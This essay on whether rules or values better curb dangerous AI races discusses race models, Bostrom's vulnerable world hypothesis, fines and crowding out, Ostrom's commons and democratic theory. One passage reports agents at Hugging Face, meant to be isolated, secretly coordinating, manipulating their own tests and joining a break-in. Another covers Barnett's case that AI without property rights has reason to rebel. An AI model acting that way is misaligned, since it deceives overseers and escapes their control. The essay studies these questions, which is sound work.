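### The value inside the model

Enmity describes what the teams want, so a value is central to this institutional model. In the formula for *s*, enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so halving the enmity does as much good as merging four teams into two. For two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, halving the enmity removes the risk entirely. People who minded losing less would therefore behave differently in the same positions, even without a treaty.

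However, enmity (*e*) covers several motives. One executive may simply hate to lose. Another may fear that a rival would use a successful AI to rule the world, and that belief about the rival could be correct. A third may care about profit, and a contract to share the profits would reduce that executive's enmity without improving anyone's character. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to lower enmity, most of them institutional, including building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects.

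They also leave out some things that might make a race safer. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, readers proposed adding a government regulator to the model and pointed out that teams may need some kinds of safety to make a system that works. For example, a customer has little use for an AI agent that cheats on its tasks. Precautions of that kind would speed a team up rather than slow it down.

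### The vulnerable world

In the race model, a few teams cause all the danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers technologies that might give many more people the power to do such harm. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

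Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A few people in every large population would want to destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass in time.

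His hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He does not claim to know the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

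Three features of the present world order make it vulnerable:

- Governments cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to make governments cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

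Bostrom therefore considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much more effective policing, and effective global governance. He thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. He thinks it makes more sense to slow the most dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but this may only buy time.

### Why better motives might not be enough

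Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from something like easy nuclear weapons by only 5% or 10%. We do not know how many of them it would take. One new weapon might need only a single person, while another might need ten, a hundred or ten thousand. Halving the group prevents the destruction only if the number needed falls between the group's new size and its old one. If the number is equally likely to fall in any of five successive tenfold ranges, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, the chance that halving is enough is about 6%.

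He makes a similar argument about damage that millions of people cause together, such as global warming. In his example, a technology saves each user some fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world adopts it. Half the world would adopt it to save 1%. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2% to tempt them, they would avert disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

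Both arguments are persuasive, but neither is about a race between a few powerful parties. Bostrom treats that as a separate danger, and gives the race to superintelligence as a possible example. He is more hopeful about changing motives in such a race, because only a few minds would need to change. Two nuclear powers as friendly as Finland and Sweden would have little to fear from a surprise attack by each other. So his case against relying on better values is strong for a lone individual with an AI-designed plague, but much weaker for a few laboratories and governments.

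He also describes a danger that no institution would remove by itself. Even in a perfectly coordinated world, people might wrongly decide that a technology's benefits outweigh its risks, and use it. The agreement test cannot detect this shared mistake.

For the other dangers, Bostrom thinks the only general protection would be extremely effective policing combined with strong global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. He argues that governments might have to build such a system before they need it, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

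Bostrom uses the Cold War as his main evidence that governments will not simply cooperate once a danger is plain. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and disarming could have saved them more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. He counts the world's vulnerability as a reason for universal surveillance and for a world government, to be weighed against strong reasons on the other side, but he recommends neither. He also suggests smaller steps, such as background checks in some laboratories and letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

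### From treaties to rules for AI agents

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) helped turn these concerns into a field of research. Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, divided the subject into the technical possibilities, the politics of firms and governments competing over AI, and the ideal arrangements that humanity would choose if it could cooperate. The third part includes the question of which values those arrangements should serve, so the values view was part of the field from the start.

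Matthew Barnett puts much less weight on values, including those of the AI systems themselves. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and so has an interest in AI arriving soon. He thinks people who fear an AI takeover focus too much on the goals of individual systems and too little on law and incentives. In his view, an AI system that cannot own anything or keep what it earns has a reason to rebel whatever its other goals are. Legal rights might remove that reason, though they might also slow economic growth. He also expects any future coup to pit some humans and AIs against other humans and AIs, as most coups split a society. He considers delay a poor substitute for good law, and points to imperial China, where rigid institutions delayed industrialisation without preventing it and left the country open to foreign domination.

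Barnett's argument has the same problem that Kant's invincible devil illustrates. Laws restrain people because nobody can defeat everyone else. An AI system that could defeat the police and the army would obey the law only if its values led it to, so those values would matter a great deal.

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) concludes that aligning each AI agent separately will not be enough, because the rules under which agents interact also affect what a group of them does. Törnberg describes how the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had organised themselves. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks, developed shared conventions and tried to manipulate their own tests, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in.

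Törnberg draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can look after a shared resource if they have suitable rules about membership, monitoring, penalties and disputes. One of his proposals concerns scientific journals, which AI authors could swamp with papers that nobody has time to check. Whoever operates an AI author would earn credits by reviewing other people's papers and spend them to submit new ones. He expects some operators to write careless reviews just to collect credits, so he suggests reviewing the reviews as well.

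He also proposes an experiment that historians could never run, putting identical groups of AI agents to work under different rules. Since the agents would start with the same dispositions, any consistent difference in behavior between the groups would come from the rules. This would be an unusually direct test of the institutions view, at least for AI. It might reveal less about people, because agents can be copied and replaced, which gives them less reason to protect a reputation. Törnberg leaves the choice of goals to humans, who must answer to the people affected.

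In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further and treat some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside the people, the state and private enterprises. They want each of the four to be able to check the others, much as courts and legislatures check each other. Their plan depends on institutions that liberal democracies already have, so it helps less with a race between a democracy and a dictatorship.

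### Reform without superintelligence

All of these arguments are most urgent if AI soon becomes extremely powerful. Kapoor and two colleagues argue for institutional change without assuming that it will. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which two of the three wrote, compares AI to electricity and the internet. In that paper, a "normal" technology can still transform society. In November 2026 the three announced STABL, a research organisation that will study what slows AI's effects on society and how institutions should adapt.

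Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by whether someone takes seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles to that transformation. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, and so do some of their fiercest critics, who focus on slowing the technology down. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and defend existing professions and rules against AI. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and think too few others do.

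Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, while sceptics answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials, but ask whether they could be faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers or by changing how regulators work. They also criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

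The institutional fault they describe is different from the one in a race. A drug regulator can be slow without anyone fearing a rival, and a treaty between AI companies would not speed it up. The regulator's rules were reasonable when there were fewer new drugs to test, and they would need to change even if there were only one AI company and it were cautious.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they doubt that the technology can be kept in a few safe hands and stress resilience instead. Resilience makes sense against many cyberattacks, which a hospital with good backups can survive. It would help far less against an escaped superintelligence, if such a thing is possible. Kapoor and colleagues are also studying whether AI could rapidly improve itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.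 The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

### Who would build the institutions?

Rules depend on values too, because people have to write, adopt and enforce them. Showing that a rule would benefit everyone is no use if the people in power do not want it. Defenders of the institutions view can answer that laws require good motives less often than voluntary restraint does. A majority that votes once for a sound law can restrain its less scrupulous successors for decades, whereas voluntary restraint requires every executive to make the right choice every year. But a majority still has to pass the law, which Amodei expects to take courage.

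Some of the competitors in the AI race also want to race. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recall that at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, US Vice President J. D. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A government that thinks this way is not waiting for someone to make a pact possible.

A leader who expects to win might refuse a pact that all the others would keep, because a real slowdown might give a rival time to catch up. The race model leaves out this reason for refusal. In the model, a pact makes every team careful without changing which of them wins, so even the leader gains by signing. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out teams with an enmity greater than 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

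Global institutions could also do great harm. *Notes From Moloch* quotes Alexander on a trade-off between "discoordination and tyranny". Someone who could coordinate everything perfectly might be another Stalin, but without any central authority people are stuck in one trap after another. Bostrom admits that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because no other country would be left to show a better way. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use a surveillance system, but this would help only as long as those bodies stayed independent.

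Alexander hoped for a benevolent superintelligence that could overrule every destructive competition. This would solve the coordination problem, but the outcome would then depend on what the superintelligence valued and who had chosen its values. A human ruler could not take its place, because real monarchs depend on generals and officials who might replace them. They still have to compete, unlike the absolute monarch Alexander describes, who has no reason to because he has already won every competition.

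Smaller institutions can fail too. Several people have proposed that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against safety goals. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) objects that these verifiers would be paid by the companies they assess, and so would have a reason to keep them happy. Credit-rating agencies were in the same position before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave their highest ratings to bonds that soon collapsed. Stout adds that verifiers would need licences, access to companies' secrets and the power to withdraw a certificate, so the proposal would not reduce the state's involvement.

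He would prefer clear rules against specific kinds of misuse, perhaps with checks on who can use the most dangerous capabilities, and he wants defensive AI to spread as widely as possible. These measures are also institutions, though more modest ones. They address misuse by customers but would do little about a company that trains a dangerous model in a hurry.

Stout's complaint is about who pays the verifiers, and that can be changed. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported that dirty factories met the legal limits. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors, a central fund paid the fees, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and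 the factories cut their pollution, although nobody had tried to make either of them more honest. But the inspectors could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again, and nobody yet has an equally reliable way to measure whether an AI system is safe.

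## Can values do the work of rules, or rules the work of values?

In Gujarat, better rules for auditors took the place of a value. The reverse is also possible, since a factory owner with a strong enough conscience would not have needed the audit. A game with two AI developers shows how far rules and values can replace each other.

### Careful or fast

Each developer chooses to be careful or fast, and the payoffs measure how good each outcome is for each of them.

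| | Second developer is careful | Second developer is fast |
|---|---|---|
| First developer is careful | 3 each | First −2, second 4 |
| First developer is fast | First 4, second −2 | 1 each |

Two developers who care only about their own payoffs will both go fast, because going fast gets each of them 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of −2 if the rival is fast. Each ends up with 1, when both could have had 3 by being careful. They would sign an enforceable pact, so by the agreement test they lack an institution.

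Suppose each developer adds a share, α, of the other's payoff to its own. Against a careful rival, care is then worth 3 + 3α and speed 4 − 2α, so care is at least as good once α reaches 0.2. Against a fast rival, care is worth −2 + 4α and speed 1 + α, so care is at least as good only once α reaches 1. A little concern for the rival is therefore enough to stop a developer from exploiting a careful one, but to stay careful against a fast one, it would have to value the rival's payoff as much as its own.

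Between 0.2 and 1, each developer wants to do whatever the other does. Amartya Sen (1967) called this kind of situation an *assurance problem* in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, a paper on how much a society should save. In an assurance problem, each person will cooperate if sure that all the others will. In what Sen called an *isolation paradox*, each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, writes that a utilitarian should want to turn every isolation paradox into an assurance problem, as moderately good values do here.

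Good values alone are not enough to make developers careful. With α = 0.5, a developer gains 1.5 by matching its rival, whichever choice the rival makes, so it will be careful only if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to be careful. Two decent developers who are each 60% sure that the other will race will both race. With four rivals, any one of which could spoil the outcome for the rest, a developer would have to be about 84% sure that each will be careful to be 50% sure that they all will.

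Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, identifies a further difficulty in the same kind of game. People who do not fully trust their own estimate of a rival lean towards the worse possibility, so they may go fast even when the estimate was correct and favoured care.

Some values need less assurance than altruism does. Hammond considers people who act as if their own choice influenced everyone else's, although they know it does not. A developer who thought like this would be careful, because it would compare the payoff of 3 when everyone is careful with the payoff of 1 when no one is. But in Hammond's model, such people sustain cooperation only if they make up nearly the whole population. One of them facing an ordinary rival would get −2. In another version he describes, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, so a program that finds an exact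 copy of itself can safely cooperate. AI companies have no check this conclusive, and an inspection is the closest substitute.

### Adding a penalty

Suppose a regulator fines developers for going fast. Each developer weighs the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If α = 0, that penalty must reach 3 to make care the best choice whatever the rival does, but if α = 0.5, 1.5 is enough. With a fine of 6, inspectors would have to catch half of all violations in the first case and a quarter in the second.

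| Concern for the rival (α) | Confidence in the rival needed without a penalty | Penalty that makes care best regardless |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Even certainty is not enough | 4.5 |
| 0 | Even certainty is not enough | 3 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 0.6 |
| 1 | None | 0 |

A smaller penalty can substitute quite exactly for a value. Two selfish developers who face an expected penalty of 2 need to be 50% sure of each other, as do two developers with α = 0.5 and no penalty.

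The top row describes developers who would give up some of their own payoff to see a rival do badly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar assumption about rival states, defining each state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Such rivalry makes rules harder to enforce. At α = −1, each side cares only about its lead, so both get 0 whether they both take care or both race, and a pact offers them nothing.

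Real developers would have different motives and would not know each other's. Suppose they meet in random pairs, and their values of α are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. By Hashidate's formulas, they will then all be careful if they expect care from each other, and all race if they expect a race. If the spread runs from 0 to 1 instead, a fifth of the developers are too selfish to be careful without a penalty. The largest share of developers who can stay careful then falls from all to half, because the selfish fifth makes slightly less selfish developers doubt that others will be careful. Those developers race too, which discourages more developers from being careful.

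An expected penalty of 1 reverses this process, although it is only a third of what purely selfish developers would require. With the penalty, the most altruistic third of developers are careful whatever they expect others to do. Knowing that, 64% find care worthwhile, then 83%, and so on until everybody does. This small penalty is enough because many developers were already nearly willing to be careful.

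People in laboratory experiments seem to respond to both payoffs and motives. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which defecting against a cooperative partner paid 7, while mutual cooperation paid between 3 and 6. Selfish players would never have cooperated, but 23% of players did when cooperation paid 3, and 60% did when it paid 6. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's earlier choices into account, as people in an assurance problem would. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, so a developer may become less cautious if it loses its lead.

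Fear for oneself can also create an assurance problem, even without altruism. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can change their pace of development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, only holding back is an equilibrium. In between, both are. Holding back is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their newest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

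In that model, a more accurate belief about a serious danger could have the same effect as better values in the first game. But the firms consider only the danger to their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also gave some weight to society's losses.

### When both developers would rather race

If the only change is that each developer gets 5 when both go fast, both prefer racing to both being careful, and neither would sign a pact to slow down. Caring about each other does not change that preference. But with α = 0.5, each would still match a careful rival, so two considerate developers could get stuck being careful and would then welcome a pact to speed up.

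The people with a reason to object to a race are not players in the game. Suppose the rest of the world loses 20 from a race. If the developers gave that loss more than a tenth of the weight they give their own gains, a race would be worth less to them than the 3 they get from a pact, and they would prefer the pact. Their disagreement with outsiders is about values if they give the loss less weight than that because they do not care what happens to other people, and about beliefs if they think the loss is 1 rather than 20.

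A government could still impose a rule on developers. An expected penalty above 2 would make mutual care more attractive than a race, and a penalty of 7 would make care best whatever the rival did. But the government would have to want this, and developers who expect to gain 5 from a race have a reason to lobby against it.

### The day-care centres of Haifa

In the model so far, a penalty has not changed α. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, gave economists a famous reason to doubt this. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four, and when parents were late a teacher had to stay with the children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. They then had six centres, chosen at random, announce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. After twelve weeks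 the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centres without it | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Lateness doubled, and it did not fall when the fine ended. The best-known explanation is *crowding out*, in which an incentive displaces a moral motive. Parents had thought the teacher who waited was doing them a kindness they should not abuse. The fine turned her time into something they could buy, for less than a babysitter's hourly pay.

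Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which nobody's morals change. The contract did not say what would happen to parents who were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. Parents learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a small bill. This explanation accounts more easily for what happened after the fine ended, because parents still remembered what they had learned. The researchers could not rule out either explanation, and they thought a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

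The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine got the opposite result when it began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that the average number of late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents first, and it justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by its cost. The mayor told the council about a parent who had been seen shopping at Monoprix and then arrived an hour late without apologising. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

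This compared two years without a control group, and nobody can tell which feature mattered most. The French scheme differed from Haifa's in ways relevant to both explanations, since it called lateness wrong and left parents something worse than a fine to fear. In online surveys describing the Haifa situation, people say a fine would make them more punctual, but such answers are weaker evidence than how parents actually behave.

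A laboratory experiment by Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, comes closer to isolating the moral motive. People accepted payment for a task and could then break the contract, leaving a partner with extra work. A fine paid to the partner made no difference on average, because selfish people kept the contract more often and public-spirited people less often. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, so that it could not pass for compensation, public-spirited people became more likely to do the work. In Haifa, the fine went to the daycare owner along with the monthly fees, so it could have passed for compensation.

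### Incentives that weaken good motives

The economist Samuel Bowles built a general argument from such cases in *The Moral Economy* (2016). One of his examples is the Boston Fire Department, which in 2001 replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days and cut the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The number of firefighters calling in sick over Christmas and New Year rose tenfold. The Financial Times review of the book explains that working over the holidays had been a duty and became something firefighters could pay to avoid.

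Most economists accept that people are not purely selfish. Kranton (2021) observes in *The Devil Is in the Details* that Bowles goes further, arguing that incentives can make people more selfish. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, an earlier survey of fifty experiments, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) found that incentives often crowded out good motives and less often strengthened them. They argue that a well-designed fine can reduce this crowding out, or even make incentives and good motives reinforce each other, so they do not conclude that governments should stop fining people.

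In the developers' game, crowding out can make a weak penalty worse than none. With α = 0.5, each of two developers needs to be 50% sure that the other will hold back before doing so too. If an expected penalty of 1 led them to see speed as just another expense, and α fell to 0, each would need to be certain. A penalty of 3 would still work even if it also reduced α to 0.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI companies. A board of directors routinely deals in prices, so a fine may displace little moral motivation there. The concern applies more clearly to the company's engineers, because much of the work of making AI safe depends on someone noticing and reporting a problem that no rule mentions, and inspectors can't fine a failure to report that nobody detects. Törnberg warns that stronger incentives can encourage superficial compliance, and that rewarding what is easy to measure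 draws effort away from less visible work. Safety tests are also unreliable enough that a lot depends on whether people inside the company want them to find problems.

### Villages that governed themselves

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that looked after shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations, some of them for centuries, without selling them off or handing them to the state. These communities had many rules, most of which they had written themselves, so their success doesn't show that values can replace rules.

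In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who did and kept half the money. At Alanya in Turkey, where competition for the best fishing spots had led to fights, about a hundred fishers drew lots for the spots each September and then moved along one spot every day. This system needed no inspectors, because whoever was due at a good spot would be there at dawn and notice anyone who had taken it.

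Most of the successful communities began with small penalties and raised them for repeat offenders. A small fine had backfired in Haifa, but in a village whose members had made the rule together, it served as a reminder of a promise, and everybody knew that larger penalties could follow. Monitoring caught cheats and also showed the others that they were not the only ones keeping the rules, which people in an assurance problem need to know.

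Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested this in a laboratory in 1992, with groups of eight people drawing on a shared resource. Groups that could fine one another but not talk fined so often that the costs cancelled out their gains. Talking without fines helped, though people were still tempted to cheat. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines kept about 90% of the maximum possible earnings.

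This is good evidence that norms and rules work better together, at least among people who know one another and can see what their neighbours take. It gives less support to relying on norms without rules. In some of the fisheries that Ostrom counted as failures, nobody could keep newcomers out. The leading AI companies are few enough to resemble a village, but they can hide what they are building, and new companies with money keep arriving. A village could also survive a bad summer and adjust its rules, whereas the world might not be able to do the same after an AI catastrophe.

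### The same dispute about the environment

The journal *Science* published both sides of a very similar argument within two years. In *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (1967), the medieval historian Lynn White Jr. traced environmental damage to the belief, which he found in Western Christianity, that nature exists to serve humans. He thought more science and technology would not help "until we find a new religion, or rethink our old one". He proposed Saint Francis, who had treated animals as fellow creatures, as the patron saint of ecologists, a title Pope John Paul II gave Francis in 1979.

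The biologist Garrett Hardin addressed the same kind of problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In his example, herders who share a pasture are in the same position as Alexander's fish farmers, and they keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's main concern was population growth, and his remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He thought appeals to conscience would backfire, because people who responded to them would have fewer children than those who did not, and conscience would gradually die out.

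This claim is weak when applied to heredity, since children do not simply inherit their parents' scruples. It is more plausible for companies. A company that gives up a profitable line of work on principle may lose customers and staff to rivals within a year, leaving the industry to firms that kept doing that work.

Historical evidence supported White's critics in one respect. The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan pointed out in 1968 that the Chinese had cut down vast forests even though their philosophical traditions honoured harmony with nature. Hardin had overlooked communities like those Ostrom studied, and he later conceded that he should have written about an *unmanaged* commons. He had also explained only part of how coercion comes about. Americans had to care about clean air before a majority in Congress would pass the strict Clean Air Act of 1970, which then restrained factory owners who had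 not changed their minds.

Hardin seems to have sensed this. His article carried a subtitle which says that the population problem requires "a fundamental extension in morality".

### Pills or parliaments

Half a century after White, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed a more direct way to change people's values. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care about their family and friends, about the near future, and about harm they cause directly rather than harm they fail to prevent. That was adequate when nobody could hurt more than a few others at once. Now a small group with a biological weapon might make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, and millions of ordinary voters are damaging the climate.

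Persson and Savulescu doubt that democracies can solve such problems with their current voters, because politicians who ask for large sacrifices on behalf of foreigners and future generations lose elections. They therefore recommend research into *moral enhancement*, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They want moral enhancement to supplement moral education, which they think has worked too slowly.

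The philosopher John Harris objects that a treatment which made people unable to do wrong would take away a freedom that gives good conduct its worth. He would rather rely on reasoning, education and law. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people become more tolerant when they are safe from disease, violence and hunger, and that good institutions can provide that safety. The abolition of slavery and the spread of human rights extended concern to strangers without any change in human biology. On this account, institutions can change people's values as well as restrain their behaviour.

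There is also a practical objection, which Persson and Savulescu acknowledge. The same imperfect people who need the treatment would have to develop it, decide what counts as moral and persuade everyone to take it. Those most in need would be the least likely to volunteer. Compulsory treatment would require a powerful state, and a world with a state that powerful and well-meaning might have less need of the treatment.

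The science is not close to providing such a treatment. Early studies suggested that the hormone oxytocin makes people more trusting, but some of the results did not replicate. In other studies, it increased loyalty to one's own group more than concern for outsiders. Giving two rival governments a drug with that effect might raise α within each country and lower it between them.

Even an effective drug would not solve the assurance problem. If it raised every developer's α from 0.1 to 0.5, each would still need to believe that the others had taken it and that it had worked. Bostrom's estimate that halving the number of would-be destroyers removes little of the danger also counts against relying on enhancement, since one person who skipped the treatment might be enough to cause the destruction. But Persson and Savulescu are right that parliaments answer to voters, and that voters who care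 nothing for the future will not elect a parliament that protects it.

### Do just rules need just people?

Political philosophers have debated this question without considering catastrophes. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that justice primarily concerns society's basic structure, meaning its main political and economic institutions. His *difference principle* allows some people to have more than others only if this benefits those who have least. For example, if doctors work harder for higher pay and the poor get better care as a result, the higher pay is just.

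The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen asked why the doctors need the higher pay. Some may need compensation for exhausting work, but others could do the same work for less and refuse to. In their case, the inequality benefits the poor only because the doctors have chosen to make it necessary, and doctors who sincerely accepted the difference principle would not choose that. Cohen compared them to a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be returned unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. The argument is sound as advice to the parents, but the kidnapper could not decently make it himself. Cohen concluded that a just society needs an *ethos*, a shared sense of justice that guides people's everyday choices within the rules.

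Rawls's defenders reply that people must be able to see whether others are complying with a principle of justice, as they can with a tax law. Nobody can check whether a surgeon would have worked as hard for less pay. An ethos that governed every choice of career might also leave people too little freedom to live their own lives. Cohen answered that people condemn racism in private life although nobody can say exactly what avoiding it requires, and that an ethos could leave room for a reasonable amount of self-interest. Rawls himself expected citizens to have a sense of justice and to support just institutions, so he and Cohen disagreed mainly about how much of life values should govern.

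Cohen was writing about what makes a society just, not what makes its rules work, and Kant's devils could obey a good law without being just in Cohen's sense. His argument still applies to a familiar claim in debates about AI. A company may tell legislators that a strict safety law would be pointless because the company would have to move its research abroad. The legislators may have to take that into account, as the parents take the kidnapper into account. But the company is presenting its own decision as something outside its control, when it could stay if it wanted the law to succeed.

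## If people disagree about values, who should decide?

Rawls and Cohen never settled their argument about justice, and Rawls came to expect that such arguments would never end among free people. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) writes that people who can think and speak freely normally end up with conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, many of them reasonable. He calls this *reasonable pluralism*. Rawls concluded that a government could unite a society behind one doctrine only by oppressing people who hold the others, as *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* explains.

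If he is right, waiting for everyone to agree about values is useless, so people need a way to decide while they still disagree. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls this predicament the "circumstances of politics". His definition, quoted in Latham-Gambi's *The Circumstances of Politics*, combines a "felt need" for a common decision with disagreement about what it should be. The AI dilemma has both features. People disagree about how fast to develop superintelligence, and they cannot each choose their own speed the way they can each choose their own religion.

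### Fair principles instead of true ones

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He thinks developers should look for principles that people with many different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than for the true morality. Even someone who had found the true morality couldn't prove it to everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would force it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel was writing about how AI systems should behave, but the same reasoning applies to how fast companies should build them.

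Gabriel considers several sources of fair principles, starting with what people already agree on. Human rights have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, though for different reasons. But the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid things, such as using AI to torture people, and are little help in deciding whether to train a bigger model this year. He also cites a 2019 survey of 84 AI ethics codes, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words required. Companies had written the largest share, and few came from Africa, Latin America or Central Asia.

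Gabriel then asks what people would choose if nobody could favour themselves. In Rawls's thought experiment of the *veil of ignorance*, people pick principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects that they would insist on safety, would probably want humans to keep some control, and might require AI to help the world's worst-off people first.

The veil is less helpful on speed. Someone behind it would not know whether they had ten years to live or sixty, so they might choose a launch date between the ones Bostrom's formula gives for the old and the young. But if the veil also hid which century they lived in, as Rawls's did, they would worry much more about extinction. So anyone who uses the veil to choose a date first has to decide whether future people count.

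Gabriel's remaining option is voting and public debate. Its advantage is that people actually endorse the result, which gives it an authority that a thought experiment lacks. He adds that a good process must be able to cope with widespread moral error, because past societies accepted serious injustices. An election may not do this if most voters share the error.

### The case for majorities

In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron argues that everyone in a society has a right to take part on equal terms in making its laws. He calls this "the right of rights". We give people rights partly because we trust them to think responsibly about how their interests affect others, so it would be inconsistent to distrust the same people when they vote. He also thinks majority voting shows respect because it gives "equal weight to each person's view" (quoted in Eisgruber, *Democracy and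 Disagreement*, 2002).

Waldron's opponents want judges to strike down laws that violate rights, because a majority that rules on the limits of its own power is judging its own case. He replies that somebody has to have the last word, and that this objection applies to whoever has it. Supreme Court justices, for example, also have the rights they rule on. He thinks the objection is fair only when one group decides a matter that affects others and excludes them from the decision. An AI company that decides alone how much risk the whole world should run seems to be a clear example.

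He accepts that in a democracy "everything is up for grabs", including democratic rights themselves, as long as people disagree in good faith. This is harder to accept when one of the options is launching a superintelligence that might kill the voters, because nobody could undo that mistake the way a legislature can repeal a bad tax law.

Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, objects that fairness cannot be the whole case for majority rule, because tossing a coin is just as fair. Waldron answers that majority rule gives each person the greatest equal chance of deciding the outcome. In an assembly of 101 people who vote at random, each has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with about 1% if the assembly drew one ballot from a hat. Estlund replies that it is unclear why this chance matters, and that if it did, the best assembly would be very small,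 since with three members the chance is 50%.

A better reason to vote is that voting, unlike a coin toss, uses what people know. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. This supports voting on questions of fact when voters are reasonably well informed, a condition that is hard to meet when the question is whether a new alignment method works. It supports voting on values only if questions of value also have right answers.

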